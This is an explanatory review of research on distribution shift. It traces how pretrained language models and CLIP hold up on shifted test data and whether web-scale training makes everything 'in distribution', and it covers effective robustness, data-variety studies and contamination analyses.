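# Does scale dissolve distribution shift? Pretraining, CLIP and the claim that everything is in distribution

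## Distribution shift and the first gains from pretraining (to 2020)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The "distribution" is how likely different inputs, and the right answers to them, are to occur. The usual way of testing a model assumes that these probabilities stay the same. Researchers gather examples from one source, train on most of them, and measure accuracy on the rest, the test set. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on new examples from that source, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on examples from elsewhere. A model that finds tumours in tissue slides from one hospital may do poorly on slides from another.

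An input is in distribution if it resembles the inputs in the training set, and out of distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. Both terms are therefore relative to a particular training set. A photograph taken at night is OOD for a model trained only on daytime photographs, but in distribution for a model trained on both day and night photographs.

Much of the failure under distribution shift comes from accidental patterns, because training favours any feature that predicts the answer in the training data, relevant or not. In a simple example from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024), 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, so a model can score well by recognising the setting. If the settings are swapped, its accuracy drops, even though the training set already contained every kind of photograph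 it now sees. Night photographs cause failure for a different reason, which is that a model trained on daytime photographs hasn't learned how to treat them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on a family of interpretable models, calls the first kind of change correlation shift and the second diversity shift.

By 2020, the leading language models were pretrained on very large, general text datasets and then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. It was natural to hope that pretraining would protect a model when the fine-tuning data was unrepresentative. A bolder hope was that broad enough pretraining would leave nothing out of distribution. Testing even the first hope requires a measure of robustness, and the obvious measures are misleading.

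### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary accuracy confounds comparisons of robustness, because more accurate models tend to do better on shifted data too. They illustrate this with a pair of models such as one that scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. They propose measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

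They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and the standard benchmark for image classifiers, and concentrated on natural shifts, meaning other sets of real photographs gathered in different ways. (Synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur, alter existing images on purpose.) They plotted the ImageNet accuracy of 78 ordinary models against the accuracy of the same models on shifted data. After a rescaling of both axes, the points for most of the shifts fell close to a line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a fresh test set whose makers had repeated the original collection procedure. Write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

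ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that typical ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, loses about 6. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the baseline therefore predicts 75 − 12 = 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy scores about 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. Effective robustness measures only the advantage over the baseline, and the CLIP model still loses 6 points to the shift.

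Relative robustness is simpler. It is the rise in shifted accuracy from an intervention, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. Any rise counts, even if the model has simply improved all round. Effective and relative robustness can even have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues tested models hardened against deliberately perturbed images on short runs of video frames, where the shifted score is the score on the worst frame of each run. On one such dataset, the hardened models were more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate, with effective robustness averaging 6.7 points and relative robustness averaging −8.5 points.

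The definition requires a trend to measure from, and not every shift has one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases in which ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions. It also cites language models that differ only in their random training seed. These models score alike on an ordinary test of inference between sentences but differ widely on HANS, a test of the same skill designed to expose shortcuts. The measure also depends on a single reference test set, a choice that later researchers criticised.

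Taori and colleagues studied 204 models and found that most techniques for improving robustness did not improve robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but its effect was inconsistent. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while a model trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection came out slightly below the trend. Gains were far larger on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, reaching 29 points, but they also varied from model to model.

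### Pretrained language models under shift

A few months earlier, results on text had been more encouraging. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and several networks built on word2vec or GloVe word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words), including LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. The newer models were pretrained transformers: BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa (similar to BERT but pretrained on more data), ALBERT, and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT).

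The researchers made their shifts from existing data, without altering any text. They split some datasets by their existing labels: Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, the reading-comprehension set ReCoRD by news outlet (CNN or the *Daily Mail*), the sentence-similarity set STS-B by source, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by genre. For film reviews, they trained models on the short expert reviews of SST-2 and tested them on the long amateur reviews of IMDb, and vice versa. The table gives some of their results, with the score on familiar data followed by the score on shifted data. Sentence-similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100; the rest are percentages correct.

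| Training data → shifted test data | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines → news paraphrases | 66.2 → −1.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Sentiment: IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
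| Sentiment: American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

In the top row, which is the paper's main result, the LSTM fell by over 35 points while RoBERTa rose slightly. The other rows are more mixed. RoBERTa lost nearly 16 points between headlines and news paraphrases, and BERT Large lost nearly 25. The restaurant shift barely affected any of the three models, which suggests that reviews of American and Chinese food are similar. On MNLI, a BERT model trained on transcribed telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. These scores are impressively steady, but the published results for this task cover only pretrained models, so they cannot show that pretraining was the cause.

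Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect unfamiliar input, so that it might abstain or hand the case to a person. They trained classifiers on the film reviews in SST-2, then gave them text from elsewhere, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and flagged any text on which a classifier had low confidence. They set the threshold to flag 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then measured the share of ordinary film reviews that were flagged too. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. The word2vec LSTM averaged 92%. The bag-of-words model flagged every film review in three of the five comparisons, because it was more confident about the unfamiliar text than about the reviews. BERT Large averaged 30.5% and RoBERTa 43%. These are large improvements, but BERT Large still flagged about three in ten ordinary reviews, which is too many for practical use.

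Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between their scores on familiar and shifted data. More varied pretraining data may have helped, since RoBERTa held up better than BERT Large and the amount of pretraining data was one of the largest differences between them. But the models differed in other ways too, and more text is usually more varied, so the comparison cannot separate variety from quantity. Quantity alone does not explain the results, because models built on GloVe were less robust than those built on BERT, even though GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on roughly 3 billion. Similarly, in the image experiments of Taori and colleagues, training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of the whole, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

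Hendrycks and colleagues left open why pretraining helped. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later supplied part of an answer, using logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some directions of the space of features. If training starts from weights w₀, it ends at

ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀.

The fine-tuning data alone determine w*. The term P⊥w₀ is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every direction in which those data vary. Pretraining affects the result only through w₀, so it can change predictions about inputs that contain something new, such as night-time lighting, but it cannot undo an association between cats and living rooms that the fine-tuning data have fixed. Experiments with tinted ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to a tint that was absent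 from fine-tuning, but almost none when a tint matched the label during fine-tuning and no longer did at test time. The shifts of style, topic and vocabulary in the 2020 study are mostly like the new tint, so one would expect pretraining to help with them.

### Replies and harder tests

A smaller drop does not by itself establish effective robustness. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), from the same month as the study by Hendrycks and colleagues, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, using the original procedure and changing only the source of the passages. Across more than 100 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and a human one, fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.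 The researchers answered about a thousand questions from each set themselves and lost at most 3 points, so the new questions were not simply harder.

BERT Large fell from 92.7 on SQuAD to 80.8 on the Amazon reviews, while BiDAF, an older model without such pretraining, fell from 77.2 to 56.2. Judged by the size of the drop, BERT is much more robust. But scores on the new sets rose roughly linearly with scores on SQuAD, and the slope for Amazon was 1.36, so each point gained on SQuAD went with about 1.36 points gained on Amazon. The drop therefore shrinks as models improve, even if they all stay on the same line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, accordingly classes the sentiment results of Hendrycks and colleagues as a gain in relative robustness and finds little evidence of effective robustness in the results of Miller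 and colleagues.

That verdict slightly undervalues the sentiment results. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that pretrained models are not merely more accurate, and their results on film reviews support this. Among models trained on IMDb, a GloVe LSTM scored 91.3% on IMDb reviews and the smaller BERT scored 91.8%. On SST-2 they scored 79.9% and 87.6%, a gap too large to be explained by the difference in their IMDb accuracy. Still, this is one pair of datasets, and nobody had fitted a trend line to it.

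Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) returned to question answering with over 350 models and 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They confirmed that model size had no strong correlation with effective robustness. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend regardless of architecture. Models used without fine-tuning, with either no examples or a few in the prompt, were well above that trend. The advantage of the GPT-style models shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Pretraining evidently provided some robustness that fine-tuning then reduced.

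*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) tests the effect of wrong training labels. The study took ten of the same kinds of model and flipped a share of the labels in the sentiment training sets, so that some favourable reviews were marked as hostile and vice versa. With 30% of labels flipped, the transformers' accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, while the LSTMs' fell only from 86% to 83%. Pretrained models can therefore be more sensitive to bad labels. But the test reviews were of the same kind as the training reviews, so the experiment, despite appearances, does not rebut the findings about unfamiliar text.

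A more serious doubt is whether the tests were hard enough. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that common shifts in language research were too mild. They singled out the film-review datasets SST and IMDb, which score 85 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks and favours test sets that differ from the training data and cause large drops in performance. A model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, but 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection that includes sentences people wrote to defeat a model. Choosing tests by the size of the drop does guarantee large drops, and IMDb is an easier task than the others because it has no neutral reviews, but the gap is too wide for these two factors to explain it away. *Whispers of Doubt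 Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), a survey of 19 fine-tuned models, likewise counted 14 successes on the usual shifted test sets and many remaining failures.

Yuan and colleagues also tried larger general-purpose models. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with no fine-tuning on the task, scored 74.5% on DynaSent, 27 points above the fine-tuned model. The researchers declined to conclude that this overcame distribution shift, because such models had learned from so much public text that it was unclear which of the test sets, if any, were still OOD for them.

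## CLIP's robustness and the search for its cause (2021–2022)

Yuan and colleagues were unsure which test sets are still unfamiliar to a broadly trained model. The same doubt had come up earlier in image recognition, when CLIP was released in 2021. CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in its data, training signal and way of classifying, and any of these might have explained its robustness.

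### How CLIP learns and classifies

Earlier image classifiers learned from a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, the researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article names from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

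CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into vectors (lists of numbers) and one that turns text into vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N captions; OpenAI used N = 32,768. It computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which measures how nearly their vectors point in the same direction. It then adjusts the networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption from the batch. A loss that does this is called contrastive. OpenAI first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's classes much more slowly that way.

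A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and CLIP picks the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. The best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet by this zero-shot method, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. "Zero-shot" here means only that CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. It had seen many ordinary photographs, and the researchers repeatedly checked its scores on full validation sets while developing it.

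### Robustness gained and lost

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports CLIP's accuracy on seven natural shifts from the study by Taori and colleagues. These are ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic renditions, two sets of video frames, ObjectNet (everyday objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a standard model misclassifies them). An ordinary ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

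The researchers had reason to expect something like this, because a model that has never trained on ImageNet cannot learn accidental patterns that hold only there. They added that such a model can still exploit accidental patterns that its training data share with the test data.

They then trained CLIP on ImageNet's patterns by leaving its image network unchanged and fitting a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to the vectors it produced for ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly, so CLIP's effective robustness almost vanished. Accuracy rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure. It fell by 4.7 points on the renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and hardly changed on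 the video frames.

Fitting to smaller amounts of ImageNet data also reduced robustness, but not by as much. A classifier fitted to 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

This result counts against the idea that web-scale data puts everything in distribution. Both classifiers used the same image network, trained on the same 400 million pairs, yet one was much more robust than the other. Broad pretraining evidently gave CLIP features that work on sketches and odd viewpoints, but a classifier fitted on a narrow dataset may not use them well. The less robust classifier was also trained on ImageNet, and the sketches lie outside that training set.

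The researchers also looked for data that was unfamiliar to CLIP itself, and found it in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, but it scored only 88% on MNIST, less than a logistic regression trained on the raw pixels of such digits. A search of CLIP's training data for near-duplicates and images similar in meaning found almost nothing like them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* concludes that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning. The approach only sidesteps the problem, in the hope that with such large and varied training data everything will be "effectively in-distribution". This is an early explicit statement of the idea, which the researchers criticise as "a naive assumption".

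MNIST is good evidence because the researchers named the training set and checked what was in it. Some of CLIP's other failures are harder to interpret. For example, its accuracy could be near chance when judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, but its training data may have included similar street scenes, in which case only the task was new.

### Five possible causes

The CLIP researchers had found that the type and size of the network did not affect robustness. Fang and colleagues tested five other explanations: the number of training images, the kinds of images, language in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

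To isolate the effect of language in training, they needed one set of images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they traced images back to the site and recovered users' titles, descriptions and tags. ImageNet-Captions, the resulting dataset, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, and the text names the correct class for 94% of them. They trained CLIP models on the images with captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels.

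The classifiers were more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, so a fair comparison requires classifiers that match CLIP's accuracy there. The table therefore uses classifiers trained on only part of the data. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
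| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

This CLIP model fell between the two classifiers on ImageNetV2 and the renditions, below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet. Captions gave it no general advantage, and none of these models was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's model, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

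The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to get rough labels for 1.7 million images, and trained the network on those. It had no language model at any stage. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both beat the ImageNet trend.

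The researchers tested over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model, using different templates, synonyms for the classes, and even random words around the class name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are equally poor on both test sets and so narrow the gap between the two scores without making the model better at handling the shift.

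The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness any better. Several contrastive methods, including a later version of SimCLR, produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. A non-contrastive method that learns by filling in hidden parts of images did somewhat better but was still far less robust than CLIP. The reasons for its advantage over the contrastive methods remained unclear.

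The remaining possible causes were the number of training images and their kind. To assess the effect of number, Fang and colleagues relied mainly on earlier experiments, including some by Taori and colleagues in which training on random subsets of ImageNet did not change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues' own results were consistent with this. A CLIP model trained on 30% of ImageNet-Captions scored 10.8% on ImageNet and 8.6% on ImageNetV2, and one trained on all of it scored 31.5% and 24.0%. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kinds of images it had trained on. In their view, language helped only indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

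The case against the other four causes is stronger than the case for variety. Switching from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness, with or without captions, so the choice of images matters. But the experiments compared only two main collections and did not measure how varied either was. YFCC might have helped because it is more varied, or because it happens to include more images like those in the shifted test sets.

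### More data or more kinds of data

Scaling up a dataset can mean adding more data of the same kind or adding new kinds, and the results suggest that these affect robustness differently. More data of the same kind usually makes a model more accurate, but its accuracy on shifted data rises only as much as the baseline trend predicts. A model seems to need new kinds of data to rise above that trend.

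Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, give a simple mathematical model of why this might be so. Suppose there are two classes, and the training examples of one lie around a point θ and those of the other around −θ, with random noise. The ordinary and shifted test sets have the same structure but their own directions, θ₁ and θ₂. For a simple linear classifier, accuracy on test set i approaches

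accᵢ = Φ( cos(θᵢ, θ) · ρᵢ · ρ · √(n/d) / ξ ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n the number of training examples and d the number of features. The terms ρ and ρᵢ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in the training and test data, and ξ reflects randomness in the training method. Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies and dividing gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = cos(θ₂, θ)ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ)ρ₁ ).

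The number of examples cancels out, so adding more data of the same kind moves a model along a fixed line, while changing the kind of data changes θ and therefore the line's slope. Real networks are far more complicated, but this simple model accounts for both the straight-line trends and the failure of random subsets to shift them. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a similar result at larger scale from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Its developers found that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer followed the same trend as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

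The study's main experiments compared six sources of captioned images: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections drawn from the wider web. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six followed the same trend.

Combining two sources made CLIP less robust than training on the better source alone. The researchers trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, one of the web collections. Its robustness was between that of a model trained on 15 million Flickr pairs and that of a model trained on 15 million LAION pairs. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate trend, and changing the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one source's line to the other's. The mathematical model also predicts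 this, since mixing two datasets averages their directions.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as diluting the better source, and they advise against sampling at random from every available source for the sake of diversity. The advice is sound for someone who knows which shift to expect, but others may still prefer a mixture because it does better than the worse source. The experiments were small by CLIP's standards, with most using at most 15 million pairs.

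In the same paper, the researchers found it unclear what should count as "in-distribution" for a model trained on generic web data. They therefore relied on effective robustness, which compares performance on two test sets regardless of the model's training data. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a robust model handled unfamiliar data or had already seen similar data in training.

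A later experiment separates the effects of variety and size more cleanly. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size but different mixtures of styles, then tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% when the training images were almost all natural photographs. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%, and adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Variety therefore helped with a style the model had not trained on, but examples of that style helped a good deal more.

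Some added styles helped much more than others, and a few did slight harm, which fits the finding that no source is best for everything. Adding sketches of some of the classes in the test, but not the ones being scored, lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%, perhaps because the model learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Adding sketches of objects outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9%. After training on quick line doodles of some classes, the model recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes, even though it had seen those other classes in every other style. Kempf and colleagues traced this to the network's internal processing, which handled doodles largely separately from other images.

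If the kind of data matters more than the amount, a small, well-chosen dataset should produce a robust model. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard ResNet-50 on 2.4 million labelled images from several sources. Its accuracy under shift was comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The comparison partly favours the smaller dataset, because the test had only 100 classes and the researchers had collected images of exactly those classes, whereas CLIP's training data was not limited to them. They also reported average accuracy under shift, not effective robustness.

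In their results, a ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million images from ImageNet alone scored 95.6% on the ordinary test and 50.5% under shift. Trained on about the same number of images from mixed sources, it was less accurate on the ordinary test, at 90.8%, but much more accurate under shift, at 65.5%. This is consistent with the dilution result, because mixing can raise robustness when the starting source is weak, as ImageNet is here.

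Feuer and colleagues concluded that size matters too, since accuracy under shift rose from 42% with 120,000 images to 70% with 2.4 million. But they enlarged the dataset by adding new sources, so its variety also grew. They argue more convincingly that data is not all that matters. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy under shift ranged from 26.6% for VGG-16, an old design, to 59.4% for VOLO, a recent one. Part of that gap reflects VOLO's higher accuracy on ImageNet, 85.7% against 71.6%, but the researchers found that some newer designs no longer follow the old trend on every shift.

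### Whether captions help after all

The finding that language adds nothing was less certain. The models trained on ImageNet-Captions had low accuracy, and a difference between scores of 3% and 4% on sketches is weak evidence. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, warned that trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones when the loss function changes. They also compared CLIP-style models with classifiers trained on labels taken from captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust when the training data came from LAION or another web collection, but always less robust when it came from YFCC. The YFCC result differs from that of Fang and colleagues, whose classifier had first learned from all 15 million images without labels.

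The quality of the text may also matter. Flickr users often write captions that do not describe the picture. One photograph of a rocking chair in ImageNet-Captions is titled "Silent Rocker", and its description begins with a remark that somebody's mother has left the building. Even if a test with such captions finds that the text adds little, better text might still help.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that descriptive captions do help, and explain how. Suppose that most cows in the training images stand on grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in shape and colour, so a classifier trained on labels finds grass the easier clue. CLIP's loss works differently, because it must also tell one cow picture from another by their captions. In the researchers' simplified model,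 the similarity between an image and the text for a class y is approximately

(1 + σ²) · y · z_cow + (2p − 1) · y · z_grass,

where y is +1 or −1, z_cow and z_grass are the strengths of the two clues in the image, σ² is the variance of the cow clue, and p is how often the grass clue agrees with the label in training. The more cows vary, the more weight CLIP gives them. With σ = 1, and with the two clues unrelated at test time, the label-trained classifier gets at most two-thirds of cases right and CLIP at least 81%, when no model could exceed 85%. The advantage depends on captions that mention how the cows differ. In a second model, about features shared between classes, cutting the captions down to bare labels removes the gain altogether.

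In experiments on two captioned datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, replacing the captions with labels made CLIP-style models less robust, as the theory predicted. These experiments only trained a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. The CLIP-style models had about the same accuracy under shift as the label-trained ones but lower ordinary accuracy, so their advantage was in effective robustness.

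Other research on captions addresses different questions. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that more descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and more robust, but by robust they meant that its accuracy on a class depended less on how often the class appeared in training. A model that is robust in this sense can still fail on sketches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same data. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, and when the researchers used them as the visual part of larger models, CLIP's advantage was on questions that involve reading text in images. Kempf and colleagues did measure a shift in style, and CLIP consistently beat label-trained classifiers given the same mixtures of images. They thought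 richer captions might explain this lead. Both kinds of model improved as the mixture became more varied.

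## Whether the test images were still new to the models (2023–2025)

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of images it had trained on. They left open whether CLIP had learned from that variety to recognise unfamiliar styles or had simply seen plenty of sketches and paintings in training. If it had simply seen plenty of them, its scores on tests made of sketches and paintings would not be evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images.

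Training data can overlap with a test in two ways. In sample contamination, the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test images. In domain contamination, it contains other images of the same kind, such as other sketches when the test consists of sketches. Copies are much easier to look for, and OpenAI's researchers looked for them when they introduced CLIP.

CLIP's developers ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets, setting its threshold for each one after inspecting the matches by hand. They compared the model's accuracy on each full dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no match in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%. Nine datasets had none, including ObjectNet, which was newer than CLIP's training data. Overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. Country211,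 a test of where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%) but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions of the duplicates often did not mention the place.

The researchers could not check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million images. The matched images could also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the matched items. Still, the estimated effects are so small that copying is unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness. The check does not address domain contamination, because a detector built to find copies of one sketch does not flag other sketches.

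### A second reference test

The measure of robustness was also open to question. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ordinary test set can reverse a robustness ranking. The researchers compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection from Flickr, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those trained on YFCC generally did better on ImageNetV2, so they looked more robust. They then built a second ordinary test from held-out YFCC images whose captions matched ImageNet classes. Among models with the same accuracy on that test, those trained on ImageNet generally did better on ImageNetV2.

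The reversal comes from the choice of ordinary test. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy under shift and makes that prediction easier to exceed. Earlier studies of CLIP had used ImageNet as the ordinary test, which favoured models trained on other data.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the test built from web data, the predicted accuracy under shift is

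β(x, y) = expit( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b ).

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), a rescaling that makes the trends straight, and expit is its inverse. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting a plane to the scores of many models. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction.

The comparison of ImageNet with LAION used 107 models, some trained on one dataset and some on mixtures of the two. Measured from a single line based on ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness and the ImageNet models −5.05, a difference of 11 points. Measured from the plane, both averages were within 0.02 points of zero. In a separate comparison, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

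The second predictor raised the share of variation explained on artistic renditions from 22% to 98%, far more than the small gain any added predictor would bring. The plane also gave good predictions for models that were not used to fit it. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION averaged 22.6 points above the line but only 1.3 above the plane, although on renditions they were still 7.5 points above it.

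A result of zero means that the LAION models' accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from their accuracy on ImageNet and LAION images together. They are still much better at sketches than ImageNet models. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it does not work for OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data are private.

### Removing near neighbours, then a whole style

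A more direct test is to retrain CLIP without the suspect images. Two studies from Tübingen, which shared several researchers, did this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used LAION-400M, an open collection about the size of CLIP's. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the vectors a CLIP model produces for them. Similarity to the training data clearly affected accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised about 35% of the test sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with duplicates there.

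For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely than that one did. The pruned LAION data therefore resembled the test images no more closely than ImageNet did. If close resemblance explained CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models, the advantage should have disappeared.

CLIP kept most of its accuracy after pruning. Pruning for the sketch test removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet trend predicts only about 14% on sketches for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Pruning for the renditions test lowered accuracy on renditions from 72.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise.

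They also pointed out that if a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. So they did not claim to have measured performance on a style absent from CLIP's training data. Measuring that would require a classifier able to find every sketch.

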